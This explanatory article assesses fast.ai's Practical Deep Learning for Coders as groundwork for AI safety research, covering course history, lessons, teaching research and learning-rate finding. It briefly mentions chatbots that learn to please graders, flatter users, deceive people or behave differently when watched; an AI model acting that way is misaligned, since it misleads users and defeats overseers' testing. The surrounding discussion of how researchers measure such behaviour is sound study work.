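# fast.ai's Practical Deep Learning for Coders as a starting point for AI safety research

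## What the course is and what safety experiments require

Practical Deep Learning for Coders is a free online course in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Jeremy Howard, a former president of the machine learning competition site Kaggle, teaches it on video. He founded its publisher, fast.ai, with the mathematician Rachel Thomas. The teaching is top-down, which means the lessons start with a complete working model and explain its parts later. Part 1, from 2022, has nine lessons of about 90 minutes each. Part 2, from 2023, has more than 30 hours of video in which learners rebuild the tools from scratch and end up with an image generator.

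AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work now consists of experiments on language models, so newcomers usually have to learn some machine learning engineering before they can contribute. A free course for programmers is an obvious place to look.

Part 1 has low entry requirements. On the course site, *Practical Deep Learning*, Howard asks for a year of coding experience, preferably in Python, and high-school mathematics. The lessons introduce calculus and linear algebra as needed, and the exercises run on free online notebooks, so students don't need to buy a graphics card. Part 2 requires more. Howard (2023), in *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion*, addresses it to "a reasonably confident deep learning practitioner", meaning someone who has finished Part 1 or can already write a training loop from scratch, perform competitively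 in Kaggle contests and work in PyTorch, the programming library used for most deep learning research.

### Ten years of editions

fast.ai did not set out to train researchers. Howard had just left Enlitic, a company that applied deep learning to medical diagnosis, and had come away convinced that the people with the problems should be able to use the technique themselves. Howard (2016), in *Launching fast.ai*, objected to leaving it with "a small and exclusive group of mathematicians" and pointed to countries with almost no radiologists, where software that reads X-rays might reach millions of children. The first step in the plan was to fix the shortage of people with the skills. An evening class at the University of San Francisco began that October, and on 24 December the lessons went online free of charge, as Howard announced in *The Deep Learning MOOC is now available!* (2016).

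The original version of the course used Keras, a library with a simple interface. In 2017 fast.ai moved to PyTorch, which made experiments easier to write and debug but was hard for beginners. *Introducing Pytorch for fast.ai* (2017) reports that every project took dozens of lines of code for the basics of training alone. fast.ai therefore wrote its own library on top of PyTorch, called fastai, which cuts this to a handful of lines. The course has used it ever since. This matters for future researchers because the lines that fastai saves are often the ones they want to change.

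New editions then came almost yearly. Part 1 was re-released in PyTorch form in January 2018, and a second part followed in May. *Launching Cutting Edge Deep Learning for Coders* (Howard, 2018) promised new results in text classification and recipes for matching recent records on standard image benchmarks. *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2019* (Howard, 2019) described a third version with entirely new material, in seven lessons of around two hours, each with about ten hours of assignments. In 2020 fast.ai released a rewritten fastai library, a new Part 1 and a textbook on the same day. The current Part 1, described in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022* (Howard, 2022), dates from July 2022 and is built around the same book, which is free to read online. Part 2 followed in April 2023.

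Neither part has had a later edition. In December 2023 Howard and Eric Ries, the author of *The Lean Startup*, founded Answer.AI, a research and development lab with $10 million from the investment firm Decibel, as Howard reported in *A new old kind of R&D lab* (2023). fast.ai joined it in November 2024. Howard announced the move in *A New Chapter for fast.ai* (2024) and gave a reason for the change of direction. In 2016, he wrote, making AI accessible meant teaching people to train their own models, but by 2024 anyone could use ChatGPT without knowing how such a model is made.

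The newer course, How To Solve It With Code, accordingly teaches problem solving with code and AI together. Whitaker (2025) reports in *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* that a thousand people took the trial run. A longer version opened in autumn 2025. Its ten lessons, listed in *Course Details*, go from coding puzzles through web programming and system administration to writing and start-ups. The syllabus includes PyTorch as a way to speed up algorithms, but students would not learn to train a neural network. By December 2026, Solveit, the platform Answer.AI built for the course, had become a pay-for-use service with free courses.

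A learner who wants deep learning from fast.ai in 2026 still takes the 2022 lessons. In July 2026 the course site still offered them and labelled the 2023 Part 2 "New!", and learners were working through the exercises as late as November. Part 1 predates ChatGPT. Howard's argument for moving on is reasonable for people who use AI, but it is weaker for safety researchers, who study the model itself and what training does to it.

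### The basic concepts in one small example

Suppose someone wants a program that can tell whether a film review is favourable. (The 2019 edition set its learners this task, on reviews from the website IMDb.) A very crude version takes only two numbers from each review, the count of the word "good" and the count of the word "bad", and computes:

h = max(0, 0.5 × good − 0.5 × bad)

score = 0.4 × h

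A score near 1 means favourable and a score near 0 means unfavourable. This is a tiny neural **network**, made of layers of multiplication and addition with a simple nonlinear step (the "max") between them. The numbers 0.5, −0.5 and 0.4 are its **parameters**. They stay the same from one review to the next, and training consists of changing them. The number h is an **activation**, which the network computes afresh for every input. Large language models have billions of parameters and produce many activations for each word they process, but the distinction is the same.

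A reviewer who liked the film uses "good" twice and "bad" once. For this review, the activation h is 0.5 and the score is 0.2, but the correct score is 1. The **loss** is a number that measures this error. One common choice is the squared difference, which here is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

For each parameter, calculus then gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. These rates form the gradient, which here is −1.28, −0.64 and −0.8. All three are negative, so slightly raising any of the parameters would reduce the loss. **Gradient descent** moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the parameters become 0.628, −0.436 and 0.48. The same review now scores about 0.39, and the loss falls to 0.37.

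The change to the parameter for "bad" looks wrong. It has moved towards zero, so the word now counts less against a film, only because one reviewer used it and liked the film anyway. Other reviews will push the parameter back, which is why a **training loop** repeats the cycle of prediction, loss, gradient and update over thousands of examples, usually in small batches. PyTorch computes the gradients automatically, and the programmer either writes the loop or lets fastai run it.

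A network with enough parameters can memorise its examples. The usual safeguard is to update the network on only some of the reviews, the **training data**, and hold out the rest, perhaps a fifth of the total, as **validation data**. If the loss keeps falling on the training reviews while it rises on the validation reviews, the network is memorising the training reviews and getting worse on new ones.

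A **language model** can handle phrases such as "not good", which word counting cannot, because it learns from whole passages of text. In 2019 Howard defined a language model as any model that learns to predict the next word of a sentence, and explained how to turn one into a review classifier. The learner downloads a model already trained on a large body of text such as Wikipedia and trains it further on film reviews so that it picks up how reviewers write. The learner then replaces the part that predicts words with a classifier and trains the model again on labelled reviews. This further training is called **fine-tuning**. It needs far fewer labelled examples than starting from random parameters, because the model has already learned English reasonably well.

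Current language models work on **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. In the text "The ending was so bad", if the model gave "bad" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is 1.39; if it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The rest of the training loop is the same as above. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

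Whitaker describes the training of chatbots as overwhelmingly next-word prediction, with some fine-tuning afterwards. That was a simplification even in 2025, when developers were already putting a lot of effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. But Whitaker draws a useful inference from it: once a conversation contains mistakes, more are likely to follow. Anyone testing a model has to account for this, because earlier text in a conversation can change the behaviour under test.

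Nearly all current language models are **transformers**. Each token has its own long list of activations, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer first runs a step called attention, which adds information from other tokens' lists, and then applies a small network, much like the one for reviews, to each token separately. In the decoder-only transformers behind GPT-style models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because otherwise the model could see the token it is supposed to predict during training. After a few layers, the activations for "good" can reflect the "not" in front of it.

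### Three safety experiments

Safety experiments test how a model behaves, what it computes internally, or how training changes either of these. The three experiments below are typical, and one person can run a small version of each on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

**Fine-tuning a model and measuring a changed behaviour.** A researcher might fine-tune a small chat model on a thousand conversations in which the assistant praises whatever film the user likes, then test whether the model also starts to agree with users who get their arithmetic wrong. The researcher gives the model the same few hundred sums before and after fine-tuning. Because almost any fine-tuning shifts behaviour a little, the researcher also gives them to a second copy fine-tuned on ordinary conversations about films. The researcher must be able to turn conversations into tokens in the format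 the model expects, run and alter a training loop, and tell a real effect from hidden damage to the model caused by training.

**Reading a property from activations.** The researcher gives the model several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones, records one layer's activations at the last token of each, and trains a very simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on statements about subjects absent from its training data, the activations carry some information about truth, or about something that correlates with it. Such correlations are a constant problem. For example, if the false statements contain more negations, the probe may have learned to detect "not". The experiment requires a fair knowledge of the transformer's parts and of hooks, which are functions that a programmer attaches to a layer to read or change its activations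 as the model runs. Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them because it can show whether the model's answers depend on what the probe found.

**Evaluating a model on a set of prompts.** The researcher writes 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones that look similar, collects the model's answers under fixed settings, and counts the refusals in each group. This requires no gradient descent. The hard parts are writing prompts that test what they are meant to test, grading answers that partly refuse, and doing the statistics. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the 300 harmful prompts, the margin of error is about three and a half percentage points either way, so a 92 per cent refusal rate from another model does not show that it is safer.

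The skills overlap, and taken together they make a fair standard for judging the course as preparation for safety research.

| Skill | Fine-tuning | Activations | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a language model and prepare its tokens correctly | yes | yes | yes |
| Write and modify a training loop in PyTorch | yes | for the probe | no |
| Split data honestly and choose a control | yes | yes | yes |
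| Notice that a training run has failed and find out why | yes | sometimes | no |
| Know the parts of a transformer | helpful | yes | little |
| Record and change activations with hooks | no | yes | no |
| Generate many answers under fixed settings | yes | when changing activations | yes |
| Grade answers and state the uncertainty | yes | when changing activations | yes |

Howard explicitly promises some of these on the course site. His list of outcomes for Part 1 includes building a complete training loop from scratch, and the course software includes PyTorch and the Hugging Face Transformers library, which researchers commonly use to load language models. The list doesn't include hooks or grading a chatbot's answers, and its applications are those a domain expert would have wanted in 2022: sorting images, classifying documents, predicting from tables and recommending films.

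## Studying Part 1: a working model first, the theory later

Part 1 has eight numbered lessons and a bonus lecture on data ethics. Learners train an image classifier in lesson 1 and put one on the web in lesson 2. Howard doesn't properly explain how training works until lesson 3, and in lesson 5 learners write a small network and its training loop by hand.

### Birds and forests

Howard opens the first lecture of *Practical Deep Learning for Coders* with a joke from the web comic XKCD, in which checking whether a photo shows a bird is nearly impossible for a programmer. He then does it on his laptop in about two minutes.

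Computers work with numbers, and a digital photo already consists of them. The bird picture in the lecture is 256 pixels by 171, and each pixel has a value between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. One pixel on the beak has the values 251, 48 and 21. For training examples, Howard downloads 200 bird photos from an image search. Searching for "not a bird" wouldn't work, so he uses 200 photos of forests as the other category. The code is in *Is it a bird?*, a notebook, which is a document that mixes text with code the reader can run. It saves the photos in two folders named "bird" and "forest", shrinks them and deletes any broken files.

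The learner then describes the data to fastai in five settings:

- The inputs are images and the outputs are categories.
- Every image file in the folders is an example.
- A random fifth of the photos are validation data.
- The correct answer for a photo is the name of its folder.
- Every photo gets squashed to 192 by 192 pixels, because the inputs must all be the same size.

fastai packages all this as an object, which the notebook calls `dls`. Two more lines do the training:

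```
learn = vision_learner(dls, resnet18, metrics=error_rate)
learn.fine_tune(3)
```

`resnet18` is an image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 categories. fastai downloads its parameters, and `fine_tune(3)` adjusts them in three passes through the bird and forest photos. `error_rate` is the share of validation photos the model gets wrong. Training took under 30 seconds on Howard's laptop, and he usually sees 100 per cent accuracy on the validation photos. When he gives the model the bird picture from the start of the lecture, it returns "bird" with a probability of 1.0000.

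The learner now has a working model but very little idea why it works, because those two lines of code hide the loss function, the step size, the training loop and the network itself.

The perfect score also doesn't show that the model has learned to recognize birds. Bird photos tend to show one sharp object against a plain background, while forest photos are full of detail from edge to edge. A model that had learned only this difference could still get everything right. The validation photos might not reveal the problem, because they came from the same searches. A better test would use birds in thick woodland and single leaves against the sky. The reported probability might not reveal it either, because the model has to divide it between bird and forest even when the photo shows a bus. A probe meant to detect true statements can fail in a similar way if it has only learned to detect the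 word "not".

The rest of the lecture applies nearly the same code to other kinds of data. After about 20 seconds of training, one model colours every pixel of a street scene by whether it belongs to a car, a fence or a building. Another predicts from census-style data whether people earn more than $50,000, and a third predicts film ratings. Howard also spends about three minutes on pictures of what the layers of a trained image network respond to, which is the closest the lecture gets to interpretability (the study of what models compute inside). He ends by sketching the training cycle in diagrams.

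Howard suggested in the 2022 lecture that deep learning would probably do badly at tasks that need long chains of logical thought. That advice is out of date, because language models now do many such tasks well.

### From using a model to explaining it

In lesson 2, learners collect their own pictures, train a classifier on them and turn it into a web application. Howard later told the class not to worry too much about the details of any one platform. He wanted them to remember that training produces a file that a program can load to get predictions, usually without a graphics card. Safety researchers also load open-weight models from files to get predictions, although they rarely need a web application.

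*Lesson 3* starts with a harder task, sorting pictures of pets into 37 breeds of cat and dog. The first version gets 7.2 per cent of the validation pictures wrong. Howard then replaces the network's name in the code with that of a newer one, a ConvNeXt, which lowers the error to 5.5 per cent but lengthens each pass through the data from 20 seconds to 27. This one-word change removes almost a quarter of the mistakes, and again the learner doesn't need to know how either network works.

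Howard then prints the model's layers, picks one and displays its parameters, which are long lists of numbers. He asks how such numbers can be used to recognise a basset hound, and begins his answer with a much simpler problem. He calculates 20 points on the curve 3x² + 2x + 1 and adds random noise. The task is to recover the three coefficients from the noisy points.

At first the class does this by hand. A slider controls each coefficient, and all three start at 1.5. Howard moves a slider slightly, checks whether the curve fits better, and goes on to the next one. To avoid judging by eye, he adds a loss, the average squared distance between the curve and the points, which starts at 11.46. Adjusting sliders is impractical for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, so he uses PyTorch to compute the gradient. The gradient shows that raising any of the three coefficients would reduce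 the loss, and that the first has the largest effect. Howard multiplies the gradient by 0.01, subtracts the result from the coefficients, and the loss drops to 10.11. He then repeats these steps five times in a loop.

This is a very good explanation of gradient descent, but the loop contains a bug. PyTorch adds each new gradient to those already stored, so the programmer has to reset them to zero after every update. Howard's loop never does this, so each step uses the sum of all the gradients so far. After six updates the coefficients are roughly 3.2, 1.9 and 2.0, whereas correct updates with the same step size would have brought the first one only to about 2.0. The bug was easy to miss because the loss kept falling, but with more steps the loop would have overshot and the loss would have started to rise.

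The second half of the lesson explains what kind of function a network is. Its building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the "max" step from the film-review network. A single ReLU is a line with a bend in it, but the sum of enough of them can follow almost any curve. Howard then builds a network in a spreadsheet to predict which Titanic passengers survived.

### A model written by hand

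Lesson 4 introduces language models through a task on phrases from US patents, using the Hugging Face Transformers library. Lesson 5 returns to the Titanic dataset and is the most useful lesson in Part 1 for someone who wants to alter training rather than just run it.

The learner starts with a table of passengers and has to prepare it for multiplication. They fill each missing value with the most common value in its column. A few very expensive tickets would dominate the sums, so the learner takes the logarithm of the fares. Sex, ticket class and port of embarkation become columns of ones and zeros. The learner then scales each of the resulting 12 columns to a maximum of 1.

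The first model has one random coefficient per column. It multiplies each passenger's numbers by the coefficients and adds up the results to make a prediction. The loss is the average distance between this prediction and what happened (1 for survived, 0 for died). The learner then writes the functions that calculate the loss, get the gradient, update the coefficients and reset the gradient to zero. This time the notebook includes the reset and shows why it is needed by calculating the same gradient twice, which doubles the stored values.

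Some predictions come out above 1 or below 0, which makes no sense for a probability. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, fixes this and improves the loss considerably. The trained coefficients are easy to interpret. Being male or older lowers the predicted chance of survival, and having a first-class ticket raises it. Nobody can read a language model's behaviour off its parameters in this way.

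Next the learner adds a layer of 20 activations with a ReLU, which makes the model a neural network. It does no better than the simple model, as one would expect with so little data, and the validation set is too small to show slight differences anyway. The learner then builds a deeper version with two such layers of ten activations each, which classifies more than 80 per cent of the validation passengers correctly. Afterwards Howard does the same job with fastai and explains why people should normally use a framework.

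One learner went further and rewrote most of the notebook independently. In the forum thread *Lesson 5 official topic*, the learner describes finding a significant bug in the gradient descent code that caused no error message and left the accuracy looking good. The learner concluded that libraries such as fastai protect even experts from such mistakes. That's fair, but safety researchers often have to change code that a library would otherwise handle. If a bug like this affected only one of two fine-tuned models, the researcher could easily mistake its effect for a result.

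### The last three lessons

Lesson 6 switches from neural networks to random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. Learners build one from scratch and use it to find which columns of a table matter. The method doesn't use gradient descent and has little bearing on experiments with language models.

Lesson 7 is about film recommendation, but it teaches a technique that language models also use. The data is a large grid of users and films with most of the ratings missing. The model gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, and it predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The numbers have no meaning assigned in advance. Training adjusts them until the predictions fit the known ratings, and films with similar audiences end up with similar lists. Each list is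 called an **embedding**, and a language model also starts by looking up an embedding for each token.

In lesson 8, learners build embeddings in plain PyTorch and then study convolutions, the main component of the image networks they have used since lesson 1. A convolution slides a small grid of parameters across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same few parameters can detect an edge anywhere in the image. The lesson also covers dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training to make it harder for the network to memorise the training data. Howard admits in his course summary that learners use many of these networks before looking inside one. A safety researcher would find it more useful to build a transformer from scratch, but none of the eight lessons does this.

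### How fast.ai tells people to study

In lesson 3, Howard sets out a procedure for every lesson. Learners first watch the whole video without stopping, then watch it again with frequent pauses, running the notebook alongside and changing inputs to see how the outputs change. Next they reproduce the results, and finally they repeat the whole process on a different dataset, which he calls "quite a stretch goal", particularly early in the course. Learners also read a chapter of the book for each lesson. Howard recommends joining or starting a study group because people who study together are more likely to keep going.

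For the third step, fast.ai provides a clean copy of each chapter's notebook, without the explanations and outputs. The learner says what each piece of code is for and what it will print before running it. This is good practice in predicting what code does, but the learner doesn't have to write any of it. Rebuilding the notebook from a blank page is harder and exposes more mistakes in the learner's understanding, as the learner with the gradient descent bug found out.

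Someone can change the data without understanding much of the code. *Lesson-1* (Siam, 2023), a student's published notes on the first lesson, replaces birds and forests with the planets Uranus and Neptune, and little besides the search terms and names had to change. A better exercise is one in which the original code doesn't quite fit. For the bird classifier, a future safety researcher might collect photos that break the link between birds and plain backgrounds, and measure how far the accuracy falls.

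fast.ai also encourages learners to publish. Many post their projects on its forum, and in lesson 3 Howard showed the class some of the most popular, including a dinosaur classifier and a model that estimates an area's average temperature from an aerial photograph. In a forum post for a university class, *Ethics in Data Science MSDS course*, Thomas urged students to consider blogging and offered feedback on their drafts. For someone who wants to do research, a write-up has the added benefit of exposing the work to people who may spot a mistake.

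### Does it help to start with a working model?

The course page for lesson 1 contrasts top-down teaching with the "bottom up" order of most technical degrees, in which students learn the foundations long before they reach useful applications. It says education experts recommend the top-down approach and lists three books on how to learn, two of which criticise the usual order. In *A Mathematician's Lament*, the mathematics teacher Paul Lockhart imagines a world in which children study notation for years before they are allowed to play or hear music, and complains that schools teach mathematics like this. In *Making Learning Whole*, David Perkins, a professor of education at Harvard, compares good teaching to baseball. Children know what a game looks like before they start batting practice, so they know what the practice is for. Perkins calls the habit of teaching all the pieces before the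 game "elementitis".

Howard says that people learn better with a context in place. He warns viewers with doctorates that they will find the course "deeply uncomfortable", because they will want to know from the start why everything works. The argument about motivation is plausible, especially for people studying alone, who can give up at any time. But Perkins and Lockhart offer arguments and examples rather than a comparison of two groups of students who learned the same material in different orders.

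The best-known research on the other side is *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, a 2006 review by Kirschner, Sweller and Clark. They argue that half a century of studies consistently favours strong guidance over leaving students to discover things for themselves. They reason that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little capacity left to learn from it. Worked examples, which show every step of a solution, avoid this problem. The advantage of strong guidance shrinks as students gain enough knowledge to guide themselves. The review covers many experiments but doesn't calculate an overall effect size. A post in Communications of the ACM applied the review to teaching programming. The writer found the conclusion unintuitive, because it seems obvious that people learn programming by programming, but still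 considered the evidence strong.

A meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur, *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021), seems to point the other way. It pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies between students who tried a problem before the teacher explained it and students who had the explanation first. Those who started with the problem scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on tests of understanding and of applying ideas to new problems, so the average student among them would outscore about 64 per cent of those who had the explanation first. The effect was larger when lessons closely followed "productive failure", with problems that allow several approaches and teaching that builds on the students' own attempts. For children in roughly the second to fifth grades, the results favoured explanation first.

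The two findings are compatible, because everyone in the second set of studies eventually got a full explanation. Neither set tested fast.ai's approach. In lesson 1 the learner gets a complete, working program with a note on every setting. This is much closer to a worked example than to unguided discovery, so the objections of Kirschner and colleagues mostly don't apply. They apply better to the later steps of the study procedure, when a beginner starts from an empty notebook and can only ask for help on the forum. Sinha and Kapur's result doesn't support lesson 1 either, since learners who receive the solution at the start have no chance to fail productively. An early edition came closer to productive failure, with instructions on the page for its second lesson, *2—Convolutional neural networks*, to spend a few hours on the assignment before watching Howard solve it. Anyone taking the current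 course can also try problems first by pausing the video when Howard poses one.

Both bodies of research are also hard to apply here because most of the studies took place in schools and universities, where a teacher controlled the order of the work and students had to attend. Viewers of a free video course choose their own pace and can quit at any time, so the order also affects what they know when they quit. After two lessons of fast.ai they can train an image classifier but not change how it learns, while at the same stage of a traditional course they may know some calculus but have trained nothing. For most programmers, fast.ai's order is probably better, but a safety researcher who stops before lesson 5 misses the part that matters most.

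The public evidence on outcomes is limited. *Practical Deep Learning* cites more than six million video views and hundreds of thousands of students across its editions, but gives no completion rate. It mentions alumni who got jobs at OpenAI and Google Brain, and Isaac Dimitrovsky, who won an international competition to score joint damage from X-rays. Dimitrovsky had already been experimenting with machine learning for a couple of years. In the first lecture, Howard says he was told that nearly everyone who joins Tesla to work on AI is meant to take the course, as are new residents at OpenAI.

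Independent accounts confirm smaller claims. Willison (2019), in *26th January 2019*, reports building a classifier for bobcats and cougars after only the first lesson of an earlier edition, but he was already a very experienced programmer. *Collaborative Filtering* (2025) is a set of slides from a James Cook University degree subject that follows the fast.ai lessons week by week, so at least some university teachers find the material good enough to use. These sources don't show what proportion of beginners finish, or whether they could have learned as much from another course in the same time. A fair test would randomly assign similar beginners to different courses and later ask them all to modify an unfamiliar training loop.

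### Ethics, and Howard's view of AI risk

In the first lecture, Howard says the course can't do justice to the ethical questions and refers viewers to Thomas's separate course. Part 1 does include a bonus lesson on data ethics, which Thomas recorded for the 2020 edition. Ethics was one of the course's listed outcomes that year, according to *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, but it isn't on the list for the 2022 edition.

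The lecture covers cases of harm from systems already in use. Thomas discusses essay-grading software, an algorithm that courts use to predict reoffending, disinformation, privacy, and feedback loops in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. In *11 Short Videos About AI Ethics*, a shorter version of the same material, Thomas (2021) stresses that every machine learning system needs a way to find and correct mistakes and to give recourse to the people affected. The longer course, which Thomas (2020) announced in *Applied Data Ethics*, adds surveillance, Silicon Valley culture and "algorithmic colonialism".

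Some of this carries over to safety research. The lecture covers measurement bias, which arises when the data records a stand-in for what people care about, such as arrests in place of crimes. A chatbot that learns to please its graders instead of helping users has a related fault. But the course doesn't teach alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Learners will need other material on how to test whether a model deceives people or behaves differently when it is being watched.

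Howard has also argued publicly against some of the policies that many safety researchers support. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, his July 2023 essay, criticises proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argues that a developer can't guarantee a model will never do harm, just as the maker of a general-purpose computer can't, because that depends on how people use it. He thinks rules on development would therefore restrict who may have a model at all. Large companies and governments would keep full access while everyone else got a limited version, and Howard considers that imbalance a grave danger in itself if the technology is as powerful as its critics fear. He would rather regulate how people use AI and keep the models open, so that more people can study them and build defences.

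The essay was largely a response to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which argues that rules on use are not enough because models can develop dangerous abilities their developers didn't expect, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and nobody can recall copies of a model once they have spread. The paper proposes safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences, but only for the most capable models, so the proposal would not apply to anything a learner trains in Part 1.

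Howard's warning about concentrated power is serious, and safety researchers outside the big companies depend on the open-weight models he wants to protect. His comparison with computers is weaker, because a computer does nothing until someone programs it, whereas a model can learn harmful behaviour in training that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Alignment research is mostly about that case, and rules about use don't deal with it very well.

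## Getting a training run to work and checking the result

Howard developed many of his working habits in competitions. According to *Practical Deep Learning*, he was the top-ranked entrant on Kaggle two years running, and for the 2022 course he wrote up a contest he was competing in at the time. The task was to sort photos of rice plants into ten categories, nine for diseases and pests and one for healthy plants. Four entries in a row put him in first place when he submitted them. He describes the process as almost mechanical and says his two priorities are a good validation set and quick experiments to find changes that improve the score on it.

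Safety researchers need these habits too, because they can't learn anything from a run that doesn't work. Unlike competitors, they also have to find out why the score rose.

### A first result in a minute

Howard's first rice model was crude on purpose. He picked a small image network, shrank the photos to 128 pixels and trained for about a minute. He then predicted a category for each of the 3,469 test photos and submitted the predictions in Kaggle's format. The entry beat only about a fifth of the teams, but every step from training to submission now worked, and he had a **baseline**, a score to improve on.

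People often put off running a quick baseline for far too long while they work on something more elaborate. The baseline may show that the simple method is good enough, or that the model can't learn from the data at all, which calls for a different kind of investigation.

Some baselines need no training. Healthy plants are the largest category, with 1,764 of the 10,407 training photos, so a program that always answers "normal" would be right about 17 per cent of the time. In a refusal test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything handles half of them correctly. Someone who wants to train a chatbot to flatter users less should first measure how much a plain written instruction reduces the flattery.

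Howard also tried to make training faster. One pass through the photos took under 20 seconds on his home computer but more than three minutes on Kaggle's free machines. Kaggle's usage display showed the graphics card almost idle and the CPU fully occupied, so a faster graphics card would have made almost no difference. Howard concluded that the time was going into opening and shrinking the photos, so he saved copies at half the width and height.

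He could then try one change after another on small models. A ConvNeXt network halved the error rate. Cropping the photos instead of squashing them made little difference, but adding black borders to keep their shape helped. Test-time augmentation, which averages the model's predictions over several altered copies of each photo, also helped.

For an experiment on a language model, the equivalent is to run 20 prompts through a small model, grade the answers and produce the finished chart. Twenty answers are few enough to read in full, which exposes most formatting mistakes. A very small model may not show the behaviour in question, though, so a negative result at this stage is more useful for checking the code than for judging the hypothesis.

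### The learning-rate finder

The learning rate is the step size in gradient descent, and a bad choice can ruin a run. In one example from the course book, a pet-breed classifier trained briefly at fastai's default rate got about 8 per cent of the validation photos wrong. At a rate of 0.1, the same network got 83 per cent wrong, because each step went in the right direction but too far.

In 2015 Leslie Smith, a researcher for the US Navy, proposed a quick way to find a reasonable rate. fastai runs it with the command `learn.lr_find()`, which does the following:

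1. Save the model's parameters.
2. Train on one small batch of data at a tiny learning rate and record the loss.
3. Raise the rate, train on the next batch and record the loss again.
4. Stop after 100 batches, or earlier if the loss climbs above four times its lowest value.
5. Restore the saved parameters and plot the loss against the learning rate.

The rate at step i is

lr_i = lr_0 × (lr_N / lr_0)^(i/N)

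where lr_0 is the starting rate, lr_N the final one and N the number of steps. The defaults in fastai's documentation, *Hyperparam schedule*, are 0.0000001 (10⁻⁷), 10 and 100. The rate therefore grows by a factor of 100 million in 100 steps, which is a factor of 10^0.08, or about 1.2, per step. It reaches 0.001 at step 50 and 0.1 at step 75. Adding a fixed amount each time would work badly, because 100 equal steps up to 10 would go straight from almost nothing to 0.1 and skip every rate a learner is likely to want.

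The finder doesn't reset the model between batches, so each loss also reflects the steps before it. This matters little at first, when the learning rates are too small to change the model noticeably.

A typical curve starts flat, falls once the learning rate is large enough for the model to learn, reaches a minimum, and shoots up when the steps get too big. A good learning rate lies on the downward slope, well to the left of the minimum. By the time the curve reaches its lowest point, training may already have become unstable, but this is hard to see because the plot shows a running average of the loss. If each new batch counts for 3 per cent of that average, a jump in the loss from 1 to 5 at first raises the plotted value only to 1.12.

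fastai's older documentation, *Implementation of the LR Range test from Leslie Smith*, compares several choices on a small network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s:

| Learning rate | Position on the curve | Accuracy after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | before the steep part | 96.1% |
| 0.005 | steepest point | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | middle of the steep part | 98.5% |
| 1 | around the minimum | 49.6% |

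At a learning rate of 1, the network learned nothing. Its validation loss was 0.693 after both passes, the same as a model that always gives each digit a probability of one half. The two rates on the slope did about equally well, so the finder's estimate only needs to be the right order of magnitude.

Learners can also let fastai suggest a learning rate. The current documentation lists four rules and applies them to the same loss curve, where their suggestions range from 0.009 to 0.158, a 17-fold difference. The default rule, "valley", finds the longest stretch of falling loss and picks a steep point about two thirds of the way along. Howard considers the suggestions rather cautious. For the rice photos, two of the rules gave 0.0008 and 0.003, and he used 0.01.

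The suggestions also change from run to run, because the order of the data and any newly added parameters are random. One learner ran the finder three times on the same pretrained model and dataset, and "valley" gave 0.028, 0.004 and 0.013. The software company Dataiku tested this more systematically in *The Learning Rate Finder Technique*, with 20 runs of an image network from different random starting parameters. Some pairs of runs produced recommended ranges that didn't overlap. The typical upper limit in one version of the test was 2, although people usually train such networks at around 0.1. Dataiku still found the steepest point a sensible choice, and advised starting the real training from the same parameters as the finder.

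Choosing a learning rate is harder when the model has already had some training. In the book's example, the finder is run on a partly trained pet classifier after unlocking the layers that had been kept fixed. The curve has no steep descent and is nearly flat until it rises sharply. The example therefore uses a learning rate of 0.00001, well before the rise, instead of the rate at the steepest point. Fine-tuning a language model should produce a similar curve, since the model already predicts text well.

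The finder also records only the training loss, not what the researcher wants to measure, and it runs for at most 100 batches, so it can't show whether a rate will later cause memorisation or damage the model's other abilities. With a thousand conversations in batches of eight, it would use most of the dataset just to choose a learning rate. For a small fine-tuning experiment, a few complete runs at different rates, each about three times the last, are probably a better guide, provided the researcher checks the validation loss and a few unrelated skills after each run.

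Running the learning rate finder can also affect a controlled comparison. fastai restores the parameters after the search but not the state of the random number generator or the position in the data, according to the documentation of *Learning Rate Finder*, an add-on library with an option to restore both. Without that option, a researcher who runs the finder before training only one of two models will feed them the data in different orders. The simplest solution is to choose the rate in a separate session.

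### Using the model to find bad data

In *Lesson 2*, Howard recommends training a model before cleaning the data, the reverse of the usual advice, because the model can show where the bad data is. His example model sorts photos from an image search into grizzly, black and teddy bears. After about a minute of training, it misclassifies under 3 per cent of the validation photos.

He starts with a **confusion matrix**, a table that compares the true categories with the predicted ones. The model has labelled two grizzlies as black bears and two black bears as grizzlies, and has labelled every teddy correctly. These errors make sense because the two species look alike. If the model had mixed up grizzlies and teddies instead, the labels would be the first thing to check.

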